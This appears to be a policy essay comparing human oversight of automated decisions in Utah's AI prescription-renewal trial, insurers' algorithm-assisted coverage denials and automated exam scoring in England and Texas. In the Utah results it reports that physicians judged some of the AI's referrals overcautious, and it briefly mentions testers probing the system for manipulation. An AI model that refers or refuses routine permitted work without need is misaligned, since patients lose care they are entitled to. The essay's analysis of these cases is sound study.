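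The AI must refer a case to a Utah-licensed physician if it finds signs of complications or conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient and the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" for referral but does not state them. A patient whose medicine is not eligible can get a code for a free video visit, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

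Suppose the man's kidneys have got worse since his last check-up, so that apixaban may build up in his blood and cause bleeding. Surescripts shows which drugs he collected but not his laboratory results. If he does not know about the change, neither the AI nor a physician who reads only what the AI gathered will find out, so prior approval would do little to protect him. His regular doctor might notice the problem, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic does not alert that doctor to a renewal, although it does send the data to Surescripts.

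In May 2026 the AI office considered requiring access to a patient's full health record. It instead recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or accept a free telehealth visit, and write down their reasons if they declined. The office feared that a strict requirement would exclude the people who need the service most, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. A patient who takes apixaban to prevent a stroke could run out and have one while waiting weeks for an appointment.

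The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often based on no better information. Clinicians covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. These are fair comparisons, but the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that missing records matter most in long-term conditions, the kind Doctronic treats.

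### How physician review is meant to shrink

| Phase | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal decision for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Every renewal decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients for phase one, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, gives the same figure. Some news reports describe a stricter rule. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Axios describes this as Doctronic's own requirement.

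The difference matters a lot for dangerous drugs. The agreement sorts medicines into nine classes, so a rule of 250 reviews per class would require 2,250 reviews, including 250 for blood thinners and related drugs. Under a rule of 250 patients in total, physicians might review prescriptions for only a few people on blood thinners before prior approval ended. The per-class rule is better, but if it is only company policy, Doctronic could drop it without breaking the agreement.

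As with a bank's payments, a short run without errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. After 250 faultless renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24%, or about one in 400. That rate is good enough for vitamin E, but one dangerous renewal in 400 would be a lot for apixaban.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a score the company must reach before moving to the next phase or an error rate at which renewals must stop. The office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. These powers are broad, but they depend on officials noticing a problem,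 and by then some patients may have a 90-day supply of the wrong tablets.

### Results from the first months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, on a small sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state gave percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

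- **Renewals:** the AI recommended 720. The first physician agreed with about 655 and wanted more information on the other 65.
- **Second opinions:** another physician looked at those 65 and found about 43 of them appropriate, which left 22 that neither physician accepted as they stood.
- **Referrals:** the AI referred 280 requests to a physician. The physicians thought about 193 of these referrals were right and 87 were overcautious.

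The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with 97%. The 97% overstates agreement, because only renewals that the first physician had questioned got a second opinion, which could only raise the figure. A second physician who reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved would probably have questioned some of them too.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which makes 91% look better. But the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so their agreement doesn't show whether the AI asked the right questions. Both physicians could have approved the apixaban without knowing about the man's kidneys.

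In January 2026, soon after the trial began, a state spokesperson told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations matched physicians' more than 99% of the time. Doctronic's proposal gives a figure of 99.2% for treatment plans, from a study its founders co-wrote on 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of those visits. The 91% from the trial is a better guide to renewals.

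About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The complaints and enquiries the office received were about customer support. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

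This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety. Doctronic has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed two months after a renewal may not think to tell the company. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

Utah has since begun an independent review of the data. About seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, so either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or physicians had kept approving renewals for longer than the agreement required.

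### Who answers for a harmful renewal

If a physician carelessly signs a prescription, the patient can sue her for malpractice. He generally has to prove that she owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent physician and injured him as a result. If he wins, her insurer usually pays. The licensing authorities can also discipline her and, in a serious case, end her career. Insurance cannot restore a lost licence, so she has a strong personal reason to read the patient's file before signing.

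Utah removed most of the licensing risk for Doctronic's renewals. A physician who reviews a renewal probably still risks their licence, because the waiver protects only physicians whose only involvement is the use of their name. But as physicians review fewer renewals, fewer renewals will put a physician's licence at risk.

People harmed by the AI can still sue, because the agreement preserves all their legal remedies. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. However, the state did not require insurance as a condition of the agreement, and an insurer pays only what the company owes.

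Doctronic tried to limit its liability through its terms of service. In the version that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed in May, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At the launch price of $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the cap above $200. A court might have refused to enforce these terms, but they could still have deterred an injured patient from suing.

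The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the trial. The state's slides later listed updated terms "to clarify liability" among the trial's improvements. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had criticised the contract as murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Better terms would help, but a court would still have to decide how to apply to software a standard written for physicians.

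Doctronic must cover any claims against the state's AI office and licensing division, so the officials who decide when prior approval ends do not pay if they end it too soon.

### Objections from physicians and the federal position

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the trial, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only once the system was live. The state had time to consult them, since it signed the agreement more than ten weeks before announcing the trial.

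The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the board's role is advisory and that a physician still approved every renewal. The last point is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't cover the period after physicians stop approving renewals.

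The board's members got some of what they wanted after commenting publicly. The AI office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a physician visit after about 90 days and current laboratory values on file. The laboratory values would probably show the man's kidney trouble. The proposal does not mention ticagrelor, another drug on the list that can cause serious bleeding.

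National medical bodies object to the later phases too. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned of serious risks if AI works without physicians' input. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, has claimed that the AI makes more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The AI may well make more checks, but nothing in the published results supports his claim about safety.

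The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could intervene in the trial. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends partly on the FDA keeping to that position, which a later administration could change.

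### Prior approval after the state lifts the rule

Utah's trial is a fairly clean test of regulatory pressure, because the state relaxes one rule while the company, its software and its physicians stay the same. If Doctronic ends prior approval by physicians as soon as the state lets it, the rule probably kept them involved. The company intends to end it, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. If the company keeps to its own stricter rule for each class of medicine, that would suggest that fear of lawsuits or bad publicity also plays a part.

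The requirement that Utah waived is also much older than AI. Banks built their oversight around models, whereas medicine made licensed individuals responsible, whatever tools they use. A survey about AI governance may therefore miss the strict prior approval in a clinic where physicians sign every prescription.

The weak point may be whether the state has enough people who can judge the data it receives in return for permission. Most of the figures so far have come from the company. In its slides, the state asks the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. By October 2026 Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Before it lets any of them drop prior approval, the state could compare their patients' hospital visits with those of similar patients who renew in the ordinary way. That would take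 longer than counting how often physicians agree with the AI, but it could reveal mistakes that physicians and the AI both make.

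## Physician review of AI-assisted insurance denials in the United States

Some American states now require a physician or another qualified person to take part before a health insurer refuses to pay for care, while Utah is testing prescription renewals without a physician. The states requiring this passed their laws after patients accused large insurers of letting algorithms decide and having doctors sign the result. The insurers already had physicians to review refusals, so the dispute is mostly about whether that review was effective.

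### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Suppose an 85-year-old woman has surgery for a broken hip, and her hospital wants to send her to a skilled nursing facility to learn to walk again. Her insurer checks that her plan covers such facilities, then decides whether the stay is medically necessary or whether she could recover just as well with, say, therapy at home.

The insurer may make this decision before she moves in, a step insurers call prior authorisation. (This check on her care is different from prior approval, in which a person checks an AI system's decision.) It may also review her case during the stay and stop paying, or examine the bill afterwards. Software can approve simple requests or predict how long a patient like her will need care. A nurse or therapist working for the insurer typically reviews the remaining cases and passes likely refusals to a physician called the medical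 director. The woman can appeal a refusal, but until she wins she has to pay for the bed herself or leave.

Americans over 65 can choose traditional Medicare, where the federal government pays for their care, or a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private insurer runs with federal money. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. That is almost two decisions per member, compared with about one per hundred people in traditional Medicare.

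### UnitedHealth's predictions of how long patients need care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 against UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth. UnitedHealth has since renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

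The dispute concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar earlier patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of physicians and made employees follow its estimates under threat of dismissal. They also allege that whenever a patient won an appeal, the company soon issued a new denial (summarised in U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

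HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room to agree with a doctor who wanted two more days. A target for the average across many patients would have left them more room.

UnitedHealth told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the allegations are unfounded and that medical directors make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. It says they refer doubtful cases to about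 122 medical directors, who have eight to twelve weeks of training and decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan a patient's discharge and to help choose when to review whether the stay should continue.

Even by the company's account, the program can influence a refusal. If nH Predict estimates that the woman with the broken hip will need 16 days, a coordinator may schedule a review for day 14 and refer her case to a physician. If it estimates 30 days, the review might not happen until much later.

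No court has decided which account is true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim had to treat the allegations as true while deciding whether the case could continue. He held that federal Medicare law overrode five of the seven claims, but he allowed the claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told customers in its insurance documents that its clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, and the case now depends on whether it kept that promise. The written assurance of human oversight therefore exposed the company to liability. An insurer could reduce this risk by making physicians' reviews more thorough or by removing the assurance from its documents.

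In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's purpose, the pay and discipline of the staff involved, and the work of its internal AI Review Board (*Order*, 2026). The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that the rate at which UnitedHealth denied post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the reviewing company naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but because UnitedHealth introduced both at the same time, it does not show which was responsible.

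The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other members as a class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). One of their theories is that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they were promised (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). In August, UnitedHealth Group asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator (*Defendants’ Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that the company had raised this defence far too late.

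The "90% error rate" that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients win about 90% of appeals. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, which would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals for every 10,000 refusals. The other 9,980 refusals could include many errors or very few, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. A high reversal rate is still a bad sign. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that federal investigators found plans had reversed 97% of the appealed skilled nursing refusals that naviHealth processed. Careful physician review of those cases would probably have caught more of the errors the first time.

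### Cigna's batches of refusals

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that doctors at the insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor told them. The doctors used a system called PxDx, which checks each billed procedure against a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as justifying it. If a doctor orders a blood test for a condition that isn't on the list, the system flags the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor can sign a batch of such claims at once.

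Patients sued Cigna in California. They allege that its doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 physicians over those two months.

Cigna has replied that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it is used mostly for inexpensive tests, and that it is used after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. The timing matters because an unexpected bill is usually less dangerous than having to leave a nursing facility. A physician may also have little to add if the list is right. But a patient's file might show why she needed a test that the list does not cover, and a doctor who never opens the file will miss this.

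A federal judge allowed part of the case to continue in 2025 but has not decided whether the allegations are true. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a lawsuit similar to the one against UnitedHealth.

### What the law requires of the reviewer

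The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for Medicare Advantage plans starting in January 2024. California followed with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, and several states have since passed similar laws. These rules all cover denials based on medical necessity, but they set different requirements for the human reviewer.

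| Rule and start date | What the person must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules, January 2024 | A physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the type of care must review a likely refusal before the insurer issues it | CMS |
| California SB 1120, January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Department of Managed Health Care; Department of Insurance |
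| Texas SB 815, September 2025 | A person must make the refusal, because an automated system may not make it "wholly or partly" | Department of Insurance |
| Maryland HB 820, October 2025 | A health care provider must keep their role in the decision, because an AI tool may not refuse, delay or change care | Insurance Administration |
| Nebraska LB 77, January 2026 | The reviewer needs some basis for a refusal besides the algorithm's output | Department of Insurance |
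| Arizona HB 2175, July 2026 | A medical director must personally review the refusal and use independent judgement, without relying solely on a recommendation from any other source | Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions |

Medicare Advantage plans may still use algorithms. CMS explained in 2024 that a plan can use a predicted length of stay to assist a decision, but must consider the individual patient's condition and cannot end care based on the prediction alone. CMS proposed a further rule on AI later that year but did not adopt it.

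The wording of state laws could matter a great deal. In Nebraska, an insurer might argue that a physician who glanced at a summary had a basis for refusing coverage besides the program's output. Texas's ban on "partly" automated refusals is much stricter, and a patient could argue that it covers a refusal when a program's prediction prompted the review. California also bars insurers from basing a decision solely on data about groups of patients, the kind nH Predict uses.

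However, federal law generally overrides these state laws for Medicare Advantage plans, so none of them would have protected Gene Lokken, who had such a plan. The state laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, whose plans cover most Americans with insurance from a job.

None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per physician. California had required a physician or other competent professional to make such refusals for more than 20 years before SB 1120, so the requirement was already in force when, according to the lawsuit, Cigna's doctors were signing them in 1.2 seconds.

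### How a responsible physician can end up reviewing very little

UnitedHealth's staffing figures, combined with invented referral rates, illustrate how the number of cases limits the time available for each review. If each of the 2,000 coordinators referred one case a day, the 122 medical directors would receive about 16 each and could spend almost half an hour on every case in an eight-hour day. If each coordinator referred five cases a day, the directors would receive about 82 each and have less than six minutes per case.

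Suppose one of these physicians has 82 proposed refusals to review in an eight-hour day and needs 20 minutes to read a patient's notes properly. If she reads 23 files properly, she has 20 minutes left for the other 59, or about 20 seconds each. If one in ten proposed refusals is wrong, about eight of the 82 are wrong, and she can expect to find about two of them and sign the other six.

A reviewing physician's pay could also discourage careful review. If she gets a bonus for finishing her queue, every file she reads carefully puts the bonus at risk. If a denial takes one click while an approval needs a written explanation, she has another reason not to look for errors.

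The insurer has little financial reason to help her. If each wrongly refused stay would have cost it $7,000, reading the other 59 files would require two or three more physicians and add about $41,000 a day in payments for care. Unlike a bank that catches a bad loan, an insurer that catches a wrongful refusal has to pay. Appeals and lawsuits can change this, but only if enough patients bring them.

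The insurer's records would show that a licensed physician with the right expertise had reviewed all 82 cases. The 59 quick signatures would probably violate California's law, because she did not consider those patients' histories. An inspector who looked only for a physician's name on each refusal would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem, the inspector would need to know how long she had each file open and how often she disagreed with the proposal.

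### Whether the lawsuits and laws have changed private insurers

UnitedHealth has reported that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, though they still use it during patients' stays. The change came a month after CMS published its new rules and six months before the lawsuit, so the rules are a more likely cause than the lawsuit. The company may also have had its own reasons.

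The lawsuits have revealed information that regulators had not published, such as the number of medical directors. By February 2026, UnitedHealth had handed over nearly 55,000 pages of records. Other insurers may become more careful about how they pay and discipline reviewers if they think they could have to hand over similar records. Yet more than three years after the first complaints, neither UnitedHealth nor Cigna has had to defend its reviews at trial.

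It is too early to tell whether the state laws have had much effect. Arizona's has applied only since July. Longer reviews, more disagreement with the software and fewer successful appeals would be evidence of a change. Counting the insurers that have a physician sign denials would not help, because they already did so before the laws.

Professional duty seems weaker here than in ordinary medicine. An insurer's medical director does not treat the patient and rarely meets her, which makes a malpractice claim much harder to bring. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs sued the companies but no individual physicians. Medical directors can still lose their licences, but their employer decides how many cases they review and how much time they have.

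### Medicare's own trial of AI-assisted review

In January 2026 CMS began a six-year trial of AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A private technology company handles the requests in each state. Doctors can skip prior authorisation, but the company then reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays.

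CMS has good reason to check some of these treatments. An analysis by the health policy organisation KFF, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, found that Medicare's average payment for skin substitutes, used to cover wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of spending on the services in the trial.

The AI is not allowed to refuse payment. An appropriately licensed clinician, a broader term than "physician", must make any recommendation against paying, using standardised, evidence-based procedures. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and never refuses care, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Officials there estimated that about 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt. Both statements can be true if clinicians reject or return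 the requests that the software does not approve.

CMS pays the contractors a percentage of the savings from denied claims, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). CMS also penalises them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates. If the share were 10%, a contractor would earn $2,120 for refusing an average-priced skin substitute. The penalties should discourage obviously wrong refusals, but they are less effective if patients and doctors rarely appeal.

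The first independent results appeared in October. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in treatment in the six states with changes elsewhere. From January to June, visits for epidural steroid injections, which treat back pain, fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other services fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not yet require authorisation. The trial therefore probably caused the decline.

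Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The figures also do not separate refusals from treatments nobody requested. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets injections for back pain and lives two and a half hours from his clinic. When the clinic wanted him to return to complete paperwork, he did not go. Having a clinician review every proposed refusal does not protect patients who give up before anyone decides.

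The public programme, WISeR, resembles private insurers in that a clinician must take responsibility for a refusal while the company that employs the clinician gains financially from refusing. Critics quoted by TechTarget argue that busy clinicians will tend to defer to the AI, a problem that also appears in experiments on human reviewers. No published figures show how long WISeR's clinicians spend on a case or how often they reject the software's assessment.

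It is more open to outside pressure, however. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS under freedom of information law and obtained about 1,800 pages of records. The records show that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six contractors for information or for plans to correct problems such as delays and technical failures. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. More than 60 members of Congress have asked CMS to wind it down by the end of 2026.

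CMS can also discipline a contractor without waiting for a trial. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS ordered Virtix Health, its contractor in Washington, to correct its failure to review requests on time. Patients there had waited months for pain treatment, so the order was justified. But Virtix can speed up its reviews either by hiring more clinicians or by giving clinicians less time to read each patient's file.

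## Human markers and automated scoring in England and Texas

Exam boards in England must have a person judge pupils' work, while Texas lets software set the only score on about 72% of the written answers in its state reading and writing tests. The task is nearly the same in both places, so the task alone cannot explain the difference in oversight. A scoring engine is not an AI agent, because it gives a single score, but someone still has to decide which scores a person should check.

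### Ofqual's rule on AI marking

Ofqual is the independent regulator of school and vocational qualifications in England. These include GCSEs, which most pupils take at 16, and A levels, which many take at 18. Private companies and charities set and mark the exams, and they must follow Ofqual's conditions to keep the right to offer regulated qualifications.

In September 2023 Ofqual told all the awarding organisations it regulates that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work breaks its conditions. Ofqual didn't need a new rule because it already defined an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", as quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The rule also covers work marked by teachers if it counts towards a regulated qualification.

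Ofqual (2024) also gives reasons that don't depend on the definition, namely that AI marks may be biased or inaccurate and that it may be hard to see how the AI arrived at them. Boards may use AI to check human marking, for example to find an examiner whose marks look unusually harsh. Ofqual doesn't count simple software as AI if it applies an answer key that experts wrote in advance.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, leaves open how much human involvement would be sufficient. Williamson writes that AI as the "sole or primary marker" would not comply. An examiner who only confirms the AI's marks would therefore probably not be enough. The paper also considers other arrangements in case the rules change, such as a person marking every answer again, marking only some of them, or just monitoring the statistics.

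Ofqual kept this position in 2026. In January, its *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July to give more attention to innovation, but said in a notice that its regulatory approach "remains the same" (reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

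Some in the industry want to go further. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked marks more than 91% of the time and passed uncertain answers to people. It also notes that human examiners get tired and drift from the standard. Both points are fair, but Williamson is right that agreement with human marks isn't enough. An engine could match most marks by rewarding long answers, and pupils would soon learn to write longer ones.

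Ofqual can order an exam board to change its practice, fine it up to 10% of its turnover or withdraw its recognition. In 2019 it fined AQA £350,000 because people involved in the original marking had also carried out some of the reviews. Ofqual can therefore punish a board over who carries out its reviews, even if the marks are right.

### The 2020 grading algorithm

Ofqual had already failed publicly with automated grades in 2020, when the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked their pupils in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm then estimated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's past results, adjusted for how well its current pupils had done in earlier exams. It assigned these grades to pupils in rank order.

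Suppose the algorithm allowed one A\* and three As in a chemistry class of 20. The fifth-ranked pupil would get a B at best, even if her teacher was sure she deserved an A. In very small classes the teachers' grades counted instead, which tended to help private schools.

When A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades in England were lower than the teachers' assessments. After protests, the government withdrew the system four days later and gave pupils the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. In 2021 it cancelled exams again and used teachers' grades without an algorithm.

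The algorithm was an ordinary statistical model, which Ofqual would probably not call AI today. The 2024 policy does not mention it, so we don't know how far it influenced the rule on AI marking. But "maintaining public confidence" is one of the policy's five objectives, and someone at Ofqual very likely had 2020 in mind.

### How Texas scores written answers

Texas pupils take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). A recent redesign gave the tests six to seven times as many written questions, according to The Texas Tribune (2024). In December 2023 the Texas Education Agency, which runs the tests, began using an automated scoring engine for most written answers in English. People still score all the answers in the Spanish tests.

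To develop the system, the agency gathered 3,000 answers that people had scored twice. The engine learns from such answers which features of spelling, grammar, structure and meaning go with which score. The developers use 85% of the human-scored answers to build the engine and keep the other 15% to test it. Once pupils start taking the real test, people score a random sample of their answers. The developers retrain the engine on those scores and use it to score everyone's answers again.

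Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) promises that at least 25% of answers will go to human scorers. The actual share was slightly higher in spring 2024, when the tests produced about 9.7 million written answers. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* contains the counts behind these percentages:

- **Low confidence (16.4%):** the engine was unsure that a person would give the same score, often because the answer was on the border between two scores.
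- **Random checks (9.6%):** people scored these to test the engine.
- **Unusual answers (2.3%):** these included answers with many words the engine had not met in training.

Together they make up 28.2%. The human scorers don't see the engine's score, so it can't influence them, and their score replaces the engine's before the pupil gets a result. This is a better design than asking someone to approve a score already on the screen.

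The low-confidence check is relative. The original and retrained versions of the engine each send their least certain tenth of answers to a person, so the combined share is more than a tenth. If the engine became worse at scoring everything, it would still send about the same number. The agency's report discusses changing the threshold to keep the total at 25%, which suggests that the amount of human scoring depends partly on a target.

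Some answers get a zero without anyone reading them, including essays of eight words or fewer and essays that mostly copy the reading passage. In third grade, when pupils are eight or nine, fixed rules like these gave zeros to almost one in six essays. Most of these zeros are probably correct, but a person might notice that a child had misunderstood the task or had trouble typing.

The agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. It estimated that having people score everything in the redesigned tests would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, or at most about $7 for each of the more than 3 million reading tests. The agency avoided this extra cost, but its budget did not necessarily fall by that much.

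### The dispute over low scores

Schools started to complain soon after automated scoring began. About 8 in 10 written answers in the autumn English II exam got zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring, according to *STAAR test scores are low as we all knew they would be*, by the teachers' union Texas AFT. The agency replied that many pupils who take the test in autumn have failed it before. It also blamed a new scoring guide, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*. Under the guide, an essay that gets no points for its ideas gets none for its grammar either.

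Comparing spring with autumn can't settle this, because different pupils took the tests. School districts looked for better evidence by asking people to rescore individual answers. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives these results:

| Requests | Number submitted | Share that rose |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | more than 4,600 | about 43% |
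| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Alpine, 2025 | 79 | about 37% |
| All of Texas, 2025, by late July | about 21,600 | 28% |

In the third grade, 85% of the roughly 450 tests that Dallas submitted for review got a higher score. This figure probably overstates how often the engine scores too low, because districts choose tests that they expect to rise, and the agency does not lower scores on review. Suppose two equally good scorers disagree about 40% of essays, and the second gives the higher score in half of those cases. If the state counts only the increases, 20% of all the essays will appear to have been marked too harshly. The agency also points out that humans originally scored some of the tests.

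The random sample is much better evidence because it isn't biased against the engine. In spring 2024, the engine passed the agency's tests on that sample for all 24 questions. For total essay scores, those tests were fairly forgiving. One required a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This measure counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

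The other test compares average scores:

(engine's average − human average) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The result had to be between −0.15 and 0.15. If essay scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the engine could score essays 0.375 points too low on average and still pass. The random sample is therefore good evidence against a major scoring failure, but it can't show that the engine scored a particular pupil correctly. Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, also applied these tests.

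Several districts sued, mainly to stop the state from publishing school ratings based on the scores. In July 2025 the Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled for the state in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District*. Chief Justice Scott Brister reasoned that a changed score shows only that a person and the engine gave different scores, not which score was right. The court dismissed the districts' claim about automated scoring because they lacked expert testimony, while the state had an expert from Harvard. One judge dissented from making that dismissal permanent. Few school districts employ anyone who could test a scoring engine, so districts may struggle to prove a fault even if one exists.

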